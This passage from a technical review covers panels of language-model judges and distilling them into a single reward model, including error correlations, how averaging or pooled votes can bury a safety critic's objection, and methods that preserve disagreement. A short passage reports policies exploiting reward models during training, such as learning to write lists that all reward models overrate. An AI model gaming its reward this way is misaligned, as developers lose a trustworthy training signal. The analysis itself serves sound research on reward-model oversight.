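The mean of the ten judges' scores explained considerably more than any one judge's score, and the learned rules explained even more. Part of the learned rules' advantage may be better scaling. The researchers used a fixed formula to convert the mean to the ratings' scale of 0 to 10, and a score on the wrong scale gets a lower R² even if it ranks the answers well. If the linear regression was fitted to the mean score, as they describe, it could only stretch and shift that score, yet it closed more than half the gap between the mean and the neural network. Reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt would gain little from such a correction.

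A language model, not people, produced the ratings while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. The experiment therefore shows that ten judges can predict a language model's role-play better than one judge can, which Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat circular. The figures also depend heavily on the characters. Each rating in the main test came from one character chosen at random, and no judge could have predicted from the answer which character it would be. When the researchers averaged all 14 ratings instead, the fitted curves explained 0.695 of the variance. For individual characters, the share ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

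### How many critics are worth having?

When critics do judge the same thing, adding another helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the others. As with a seed ensemble, the average of *k* critics has an error variance of ρ*v* + (1 − ρ)*v*/*k*, where *v* is each critic's error variance and ρ is the correlation between any two critics' errors.

In practice, correlations differ from pair to pair. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows that the same formula still holds on average for panels drawn at random from a fixed pool, with the pool's average variance and covariance replacing *v* and ρ*v*.

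If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.39, averaging five critics leaves 51% of a single critic's error variance and averaging nine leaves 46%. No number of critics can get it below 39%. Going from five critics to nine takes 80% more compute and removes only about a tenth of the remaining error variance.

The same relationship gives an *effective number* of critics, which is the number of fully independent critics whose average would have the same variance:

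$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | 3 critics | 5 critics | 10 critics | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. If every critic overrates every answer by half a point, the average does too, and the variance stays the same. That bias wouldn't change any ranking, but a shared preference for lists or long answers would.

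### Measurements on language-model judges

Several teams measured these correlations in 2026. They usually marked each judge's verdicts as right or wrong against a reference answer, then calculated how strongly two judges' mistakes coincided.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. One panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompts, and another consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE*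 (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

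Li and colleagues estimate that 32 judges have an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2 on sentence tasks like Kohli's. They add that this number depends on what the judges are used for. When they measured how well the judges' votes reproduced the spread of human opinion, the same 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds the least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of only Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of only MiniMax. At 0.94, even an unlimited number of votes would be worth less than 1.1 independent ones. This may be why repeating a judge three or five times helped so little in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric*. Retraining a judge with a new seed isn't much better. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only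 in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of judges by just 0.11.

Choosing models from different developers helps in some studies and hardly at all in others. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimates that only a small part of the overlap arises because some items are hard for every judge.

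A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier models had the lowest in the table, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. The ten small judges' vote was right on only 60.3%, partly because the researchers counted ties as wrong. The low number does mean that voting added little to the frontier models' accuracy, which already averaged 92% individually. On a second dataset, which covers safety, their majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, below their individual average of 71%.

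Whether a panel beats its best member varies too. Kohli's panel did not, or not by a meaningful amount:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel because Kohli could only identify the best of the nine judges after seeing the results, which favours whichever judge was lucky. But luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 6.5 points over 1,000 items. The panel also beat the average judge by 4.5 points on the first set of sentence pairs, so it protects a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust. With a few hundred reliably labelled examples, the developer might do just as well by finding the best judge and using it alone.

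The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, despite having an effective number of only 2.6 independent judges. Two or three independent opinions can still be better than one, especially if the judges are about equally good. In Kohli's second set of sentence pairs, one judge was far more accurate than the panel, and a plain vote let weaker judges overrule it. Weighting by accuracy left the panel at 77.7% there, even though giving better judges more weight, much as Weaver does with its verifiers, ought to help in such a case. Across the four tests, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

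Changing the panel's members works better than changing their weights. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their votes were 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure. The removed judges ranked among the top six individually but were redundant, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Hossain and colleagues saw something similar when they added five small open models to six frontier ones. On RewardBench, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best frontier models alone were still more accurate.

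All of these measurements come from judges answering the same question. In a panel of specialised critics, each critic's errors concern a different quality, so the effective number is a poor measure of how much the panel covers. The critics can still share errors, though. If the accuracy and helpfulness critics come from the same language model, a confident tone might lead both to score an answer too highly.

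### What a replacement has to preserve

A reward model that replaces a panel should preserve the panel's accuracy, the warning developers get when critics disagree, and the record of which critic objected.

How much accuracy a panel adds over a single critic depends on how much its critics differ. When they cover different qualities, as in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, a replacement that matched only the best critic would lose a lot of accuracy. If the critics are nearly identical, one of them may already be an adequate replacement without distillation.

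Disagreement among the judges is a useful warning, but it misses some errors. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set of sentence pairs, and they were right about 90.9% of those. Where at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If a developer had people check all 681 disputed items, they would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes. The remaining 29 or so had unanimous support. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so disputes are probably less common in ordinary use.

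Disagreement among reward models can also show that a policy has started to exploit them. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with clean labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores almost tripled while the policy trained on their mean. With noisy labels, the variance grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. A developer could monitor the variance and stop training when it rises. This would not have caught the policies that learned to write lists, because all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave lists high scores.

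Developers using a panel of specialised critics need to know which critic objected to an answer. An answer that the safety critic rejects may need to be blocked, while one that the conciseness critic dislikes may only need editing. Developers also need each critic's verdict to repair the panel. Kohli found that leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro made the panel 1.3 points more accurate, which nobody could have discovered from the combined verdicts. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales, the plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned rules, which can fit a correction to each judge, lost much less.

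Separate scores also let Sprejer and colleagues check how much each judge contributed to the final score. Truthfulness and instruction-following mattered most, and harmlessness was among the least important qualities, which they call a concern for safety-critical uses. Their measure reflects statistical significance, so a judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would appear unimportant even if its rare low scores flagged serious problems. A developer who has the harmlessness judge's scores can look up the answers it scored low and decide whether a low harmlessness score should rule out an answer regardless of its other scores.

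## What is lost when several judgements become one score?

A student that reproduces its training targets perfectly can still miss a safety critic's objection, because combining the critics' scores may have removed the objection before training began. In the running example, answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.0 for safety, while answer B scores 0.6 on all three. Both answers have a mean of 0.6, so averaging ranks them equally, while taking the minimum ranks B higher. Developers choose rules like these deliberately. They can also combine critics without choosing a rule, by putting all the critics' labels into one dataset, in which case the training loss determines how the judgements are combined.

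### Mixing scores averages the critics

To save compute, a developer might send each answer to one critic chosen at random, and train the student on all the scores together using squared error. If the student gives an answer the score *r*, and each of *k* critics is equally likely to have supplied the label, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r - s_i)^2 = (r-\bar{s})^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

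The last term is the variance of the critics' scores, which the student can't change. The other term is zero when the student outputs the mean. For A the expected error is (*r* − 0.6)² + 0.18, so the best possible student outputs 0.6 and still has an error of 0.18. During training, this remaining error is indistinguishable from random noise in the labels.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't among the model's inputs, such as an annotator's income or the instructions they received. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, least-squares training gives each answer its average score over the hidden context. When a dataset mixes labels from a panel of critics, the hidden context is which critic supplied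 each label.

Each critic's weight in this average is its share of the labels. If the safety critic is expensive and scores only a tenth of the answers, the student's score for A rises to 0.81 and A beats B. If the safety critic scores half of them, A gets 0.45 and loses. A decision about the labelling budget can therefore change how much safety counts without anybody noticing. The choice of loss also affects how the scores are combined. A student that minimises the absolute error learns the median, which is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

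None of this happens if the student can infer which critic supplied a label. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so a reward model trained on both parts could infer from the prompt which standard applied. A developer with a panel can deliberately create a similar effect by putting the critic's name in the student's input. The student can then learn each critic's scores separately, but it has to run once per critic to report them all.

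### Pooling votes hides how serious an objection is

Developers who distrust the critics' scales may ask each critic only which of two answers it prefers. Between A and B, the accuracy and helpfulness critics pick A and the safety critic picks B. If *d* is the student's score for A minus its score for B, Bradley-Terry training on these votes minimises

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-d)$$

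The slope of this expression is σ(*d*) − 2/3, which is zero when *d* = ln 2, or about 0.69. The student therefore scores A higher, although the two answers have the same mean score and A has the lower minimum.

The gap would be the same if the safety critic had given A 0.59 instead of 0.0, since it would still have voted for B. The strength of the other critics' preferences doesn't matter either. If A scored 0.61 for accuracy, 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.0 for safety, its mean would be 0.41 against B's 0.60, but the votes would still favour A by two to one. A trivial preference can also have a large effect if every critic shares it. When all three critics prefer one answer by 0.01, a larger gap always fits the votes better, so the gap grows until regularisation or the end of training stops it.

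A developer can avoid this by applying the aggregation rule to the scores before turning them into pairs. After training, the developer can't correct the problem from the student's score, because any formula gives two answers with the same score the same result. To recover the safety critic's objection, the developer would have to run a critic on the answer again.

### Pooled preferences follow the Borda count

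With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on what else is in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of votes that prefer *a* to *b*, and 𝒜 is the set of answers, the Borda count of *a* is its average share of the votes:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

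Ties count as half a vote, and so does an answer's comparison with itself. The proof uses the fact that, without regularisation, each answer's predicted wins at the lowest training loss, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can represent any function, conditions that a real reward model satisfies only roughly.

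The Borda count is equivalent to replacing each critic's score with the answer's percentile in that critic's ranking, then averaging the percentiles. Computing it this way makes its effect on a panel easier to see. Suppose the policy also writes answer C, which scores 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer D, which scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Answers in the dataset | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Student prefers |
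|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.42 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.61 | 0.61 | neither |
| A, B, C and D | 0.63 | 0.71 | B |

Every critic's scores for A and B are unchanged. But C and D fall between A and B on safety, which widens the gap between A's and B's safety percentiles. They fall below both answers on the other two qualities, which narrows the percentile gaps there. Whether the student scores the unsafe answer higher therefore depends on which other answers the policy generated.

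Percentiles do remove the problem of critics scoring on different scales, and they stop one faulty critic from dominating the panel with extreme scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that giving extreme preferences less weight can be good or bad. Their example of the harm is an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Pooled votes teach the assistant to mention the grants less, although including the information matters far more to the low-income minority than omitting it does to the majority. A safety critic can be in the same position as that minority.

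Winning a majority against every other option doesn't guarantee the top rank either. In one of the paper's constructions, 60% of voters value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, so its average value is 6. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. B has an average value of 2.8, but it beats C with 90% of the votes. B's Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57, so the reward model ranks B higher.

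A better training algorithm would not solve this, because the votes don't contain the missing information. Suppose two voters both value option *a* at 0. If they value option *b* at 3 and −1, its average is 1, so *b* is better. If they value *b* at 1 and −3, its average is −1, so *a* is better. The votes split evenly both times, so no method that uses only votes can distinguish the two cases.

Votes recover the order of the average scores when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. That is a reasonable approximation for a seed ensemble whose members err about equally on all answers, but a poor one for a panel, whose critics may agree completely about answer B and disagree sharply about answer A. However, a panel's developer usually also has the critics' numerical scores, and loses this information only by discarding them.

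### Learning a distribution from votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a voter prefers *a* to *b*, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, and training raises the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer.

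The model can't learn the spread from votes on one pair of answers. A two-to-one vote fits any values for which the gap between the means is 0.43 times the combined spread, so a small gap with a small spread fits as well as a large gap with a large spread. The model has to learn the spread from many comparisons, in which a controversial answer loses some votes even to poor answers and wins some even against good ones.

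The researchers tested the method on reward models built from LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the HH-RLHF dataset. To stop the prompts from giving away the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of it by the opposite standard. They then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful answer.

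| Labels and ranking method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
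| Both, ten score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models reduced harmful choices when answers were ranked by the bottom of their score range, which works like a softer version of the minimum rule. The best result cut harmful choices from 47 to 25 out of 187, a little over half the distance to the 7 of the model trained only on harmlessness. When answers were ranked by their mean scores, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did, so learning a distribution did not help by itself.

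The method can also show that a dataset mixes standards. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves and attributes the rest to hidden context. In the version with a mean and a spread, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

The researchers never trained a policy against these reward models, so they only infer that such a policy would be safer. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels just 63% of the time when it judged by the same standard, so the relabelled half is very noisy. The method also doesn't show which standard an answer violates. It makes most sense when nobody recorded how each label was produced. A developer with a panel has that record and can train a separate safety score, which did much better on these jailbreak prompts than any pooled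 model.

### Distilling the disagreement of an ensemble

A student can also learn the spread directly from the teachers' outputs. Researchers first developed methods for this with image classifiers, which output a probability for each possible label. Ordinary ensemble distillation trains the student φ to match the average of *M* teachers' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y\mid x)\;\Big\|\;p_\phi(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

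Suppose two classifiers look at a photograph. If each gives cat and dog a 50% probability, the average is 50% for each. The average is the same if one classifier is certain that it's a cat and the other that it's a dog. Malinin and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a formula for knowledge uncertainty:

$$\text{knowledge uncertainty} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

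*H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly spread a set of probabilities is. When both classifiers give each label a probability of 0.5, both terms are 0.69 and the difference is zero. When each classifier gives a different label a probability of 1, the average still has an entropy of 0.69 but each classifier has an entropy of zero, so the knowledge uncertainty is 0.69. A student that learned only the average can't calculate the knowledge uncertainty.

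*Ensemble distribution distillation*, the method Malinin and colleagues propose, trains the student to describe the whole set of teachers. For each input, the student outputs the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. Training makes the teachers' actual outputs as likely as possible under it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distribution}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(p_m(x)\mid\alpha_\phi(x)\big)\right]$$

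For the photograph, parameters of (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5) both give an average probability of 50% for cat. With (50, 50), nearly all the teachers give cat a probability close to 50%, whereas with (0.5, 0.5), most give it a probability close to 0 or 100%.

The researchers distilled ensembles of 100 networks. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The last column shows the chance that a model is more uncertain about an image from an unfamiliar collection than about one from a familiar collection. Guessing would score 50%.

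| Model | Classification error | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3% | 88.4% |
| Student of the average | 28.0% | 73.8% |
| Student of the average, with extra images | 28.2% | 80.6% |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| Student of the distribution, with extra images | 28.0% | 86.5% |

The student that learned the average kept more than half of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy but none of its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. The student that learned the distribution kept much of both. But on the simpler CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, it made errors on 7.3% of images, compared with 6.7% for the student that learned the average.

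The extra images came from a different dataset, and the students learned how the ensemble responded to them. These images helped because an ensemble's members agree most on their own training data, which therefore contain few examples of disagreement. In an experiment with artificial data, the student showed little knowledge uncertainty far from its training points until the researchers added points there. A developer distilling reward models would presumably need the critics to score some strange answers as well as typical ones.

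### One head per teacher

A Dirichlet distribution summarises the teachers as a group and doesn't record which teacher gave which output. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, gave the student a shared backbone and one head for each teacher. Each head learns to match its own teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\phi,m}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

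Ordinary distillation averages the teachers' outputs and then measures the student's error against that average. Hydra gives the student one head per teacher, measures each head's error against its own teacher, and then averages the errors, so opposing verdicts don't cancel. Training starts with a single head that learns the ensemble's average. Hydra then copies this head for each teacher and trains each copy to match its teacher.

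They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of 50 networks.

| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge uncertainty | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.1055 | 100% |
| Student of the average | 89.3% | cannot be measured | 2% |
| Student of the distribution | 87.3% | 0.0280 | 2% |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.0074 | 13.3% |

Hydra was the most accurate student, but its heads retained only 7% of the ensemble's disagreement. Giving a student one head per teacher therefore doesn't guarantee that the heads will differ as much as the teachers did. Hydra's heads started as identical copies and shared all but the last part of the network, which may have kept them too similar. Hydra did better with rotated images of handwritten digits, where its knowledge uncertainty differed from the ensemble's by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.29 for the student that learned the distribution.

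Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) warn in *Regression Prior Networks* that separate heads may be too small to reproduce each teacher in detail. Splitting the network earlier could fix this, but the model would take more compute to run. The problem may be less severe for a panel. Members of a seed ensemble often differ in small, irregular ways, whereas the accuracy critic gives A a score of 0.9 and the safety critic gives it 0.0. Heads with such different targets can hardly remain alike.

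### From labels to numerical scores

Reward models output numbers rather than probabilities for labels, so *Regression Prior Networks* is closer to their case. Each teacher in that paper predicts a normal distribution, which gives both a number and a margin of error. The student outputs a distribution over the teachers' means and precisions (inverse variances), and is trained to make the teachers' actual means and precisions likely under it. The paper tests this on synthetic data, standard regression datasets and estimating distances in photographs, and reports performance competitive with ensembles.

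Most critics return a single number without a margin of error, and a simpler loss would do for them. The student could output a mean μ and a spread σ and minimise

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\frac{(s_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma\right]$$

This is lowest when μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the critics' scores. Answers like B, on which the critics agree exactly, need a small floor on σ. For A, the student would learn a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.18. The developer could apply the mean-minus-variance rule after distillation and change λ without training a new student.

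The mean and variance of the critics' scores don't show which critic gave the low score. An answer that scores 0.0 for accuracy and 0.9 for helpfulness and safety has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.18, and so does an answer that scores 0.0 for safety and 0.9 for the other two. A student that predicts only the mean and variance would give the same output for a harmlessly wrong answer and a dangerous one. To distinguish them, it needs a separate output for each critic.

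### The latent-factor method

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, looked for a method that was easier to train than a Dirichlet student and kept more of the disagreement than Hydra. They describe teacher *i*'s output for an input *x* as

$$f_i(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^{\top} z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The student network produces μ(*x*), the average output, and Φ(*x*), a short list of numbers that describes how the teachers tend to differ on that input. (This Φ is unrelated to the normal distribution above.) The list *zᵢ* describes teacher *i* and stays the same for every input.

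One factor is enough for the three critics in the running example. The student would output μ = 0.6 for both answers, with Φ = 0.42 for A and Φ = 0 for B. With *z* = −1.41 for the safety critic and 0.71 for each of the others, the formula recovers scores of about 0.0, 0.9 and 0.9 for A, and 0.6 from every critic for B.

Training alternates between estimating each teacher's *z* and adjusting the network to fit the teachers' outputs. At inference, the method draws new random values of *z* to simulate as many teachers as needed. This suits a seed ensemble, whose members are interchangeable. On a panel, a random *z* would describe a critic with priorities that nobody chose, so a developer would do better to keep the fitted *z* for each critic. In principle, *k* − 1 factors can represent *k* critics exactly, and the model is then much like one with a separate head for each critic.

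On CIFAR-100, the latent-factor student classified 79.7% of images correctly, compared with 77.4% for Hydra and 81.4% for the teachers. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for Hydra and 1.4 for the teachers. A later version of the Dirichlet method had a gap of 7.4 points but classified only 67.6% of images correctly.

The researchers also predicted numerical values, which is more like predicting rewards. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the teachers' 95% intervals contained the true price 96.1% of the time, compared with 94.1% for separate small students (one for each teacher), 92.4% for the latent-factor student and 90.0% for Hydra. The researchers also tested language models on deciding whether one text follows from another. The larger teachers were right 75.1% of the time, the latent-factor student 67.1% and Hydra 62.8%.

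### How distillation changes uncertainty

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) studied distillation from a single teacher whose outputs vary between attempts. They measured how much one student's outputs vary and how much separately trained students differ. In their language-model experiments, a small version of GPT-2 learned to answer biomedical questions from answers that GPT-2 had written.

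When the student saw one sampled answer to each question, its own answers varied less than the teacher's. The researchers attribute this to training on a single draw from many possible answers. But some of the paper's other experiments didn't show this narrowing. When the researchers trained 20 students on the same fixed answers from the same starting weights, the students' answers varied negligibly more than the teacher's. Small classifiers trained only on a teacher's most likely label were about as uncertain as the teacher. Distillation can narrow a student's range of outputs, but this evidence doesn't show that it always does.

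Small changes to the language model's starting weights, by contrast, produced students that differed considerably. Such differences would not substitute for the panel's disagreement. If a developer trained several students on the panel's average, every student would learn the same target of 0.6 for A, and any spread in their scores would come from their starting weights and training rather than from the critics.

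Cui and Pei recommend averaging several outputs from the teacher, which removes noise from the training target much as averaging a seed ensemble does. With five teacher answers per question instead of one, the similarity between the student's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.365. Averaging should also help when a critic gives the same answer different scores on repeated runs. This is safe as long as the scores come from one critic, because averaging scores from different critics removes their conflicts along with the noise.

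### Conflicts of values and gaps in knowledge

Of the methods that preserve disagreement, these papers tested only distributional preference learning on reward models. The votes in that test came from people and GPT-3.5, not from a panel of trained critics.

| Method | What the student outputs | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | A range of scores, learned from votes | Reward models |
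| Ensemble distribution distillation | A distribution over label probabilities | Artificial data, images |
| Its extension to regression | A distribution over means and precisions | Numerical prediction, distances in photographs |
| Hydra | One output per teacher | Images, numerical prediction |
| Latent-factor method | A mean and a few factors | Images, text classification, numerical prediction |

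The other methods would have to be modified to work on a panel. The formula for knowledge uncertainty assumes that the teachers attempt the same task, so on a panel it would count a conflict between accuracy and safety as a gap in knowledge. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the spread in their method doesn't measure a lack of data either, and could remain even with unlimited data.

Agreement among critics can also be mistaken for confidence. Three specialised critics can all give an unfamiliar answer 0.6 because none of them was trained on anything like it.

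A developer could separate the two by training a small seed ensemble for each critic. The total variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{variance between the critics' average scores}}_{\text{different qualities}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance within each critic's ensemble}}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}$$

Suppose each critic has two versions, trained with different seeds. For answer A, both accuracy versions and both helpfulness versions give 0.9, while both safety versions give 0.0. The variance is 0.18, all of it between critics. For an unfamiliar answer, each critic's two versions might give 0.2 and 1.0. Every critic then averages 0.6, so the critics appear to agree, but the variance within each one is 0.16.

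The student could learn both parts as separate outputs. The additional critics would run only while labelling the training data, so distillation would take more compute, but using the student would take barely any more. None of the papers here tests such a student, and the members of each seed ensemble could still share errors.

A single variance penalty lowers the reward whether the disagreement is between versions of one critic or between different critics, but the two cases need different responses. If versions of one critic disagree, the developer can collect more labels for answers of that kind or keep the policy away from them until the critic improves. If the accuracy and safety critics disagree about an answer, somebody has to decide which should prevail.

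## How closely have distilled models matched their panels?

Aggregation can discard a critic's objection even when the student reproduces the combined score perfectly, and real students add further errors. A developer can measure those errors by comparing the student's scores with the panel's on answers the student did not see in training.

### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure is pair agreement, the share of answer pairs that the panel and the student put in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. A rank correlation compares how the two order a whole list. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ, a common rank correlation, equals twice the pair agreement minus one, so it runs from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. Score error, such as the mean squared difference, compares the scores themselves.

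These measures can favour different students. Suppose a panel and two students score four answers to the same prompt:

| | Scores for the four answers | Pairs in the panel's order | Rank correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 | | | |
| Student P | 0.80, 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| Student Q | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.101 |

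Student P has a far smaller score error than Student Q, but in best-of-4 it gives a different answer the top score than the panel does. Student Q halves every score, which makes no difference to best-of-4 or to the usual form of GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their spread. The halving would matter to a developer who blocks every answer that scores below 0.3, because they would block the third answer using Q's scores but not using the panel's.

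Even high agreement doesn't prove that the student has learned to imitate the panel, since two judges agree whenever both are right. If the panel orders a share *a* of pairs correctly and the student a share *b*, then

$$a+b-1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

A panel that is right on 90% of pairs and a student that is right on 85% must agree on 75% to 95% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 78%. To account for this baseline agreement, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a control student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. Only agreement above the control's level shows that a student has learned something particular to its own teacher.

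Measured agreement also depends on which answers the developer tests. It is higher on pairs with an obvious winner. Agreement on held-out answers from the same source as the training data reveals little about agreement on the answers a policy will write after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, so a developer needs to test those later answers separately.

### Accurate students that don't match their teachers

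Stanton and colleagues measured how often student and teacher image classifiers gave an image the same label. In an easy case, they trained a small network to copy another of the same design that recognised handwritten digits. The teacher was right on only about 85% of test images, but with enough training images the student gave the same label as the teacher on over 99%, so it had copied the teacher's mistakes too.

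Copying failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, where a larger network and its identically designed student agreed on less than 80% of test images. With little extra training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it was not a faithful copy. When the researchers added computer-generated images to the training data, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

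Greater fidelity is more useful when the teacher is much better than the student would be alone. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the extra images raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy. With an ensemble of five, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. However, control students taught by a different ensemble often agreed with the five-network ensemble nearly as well, so much of the 86% came from student and teacher both classifying the same images correctly.

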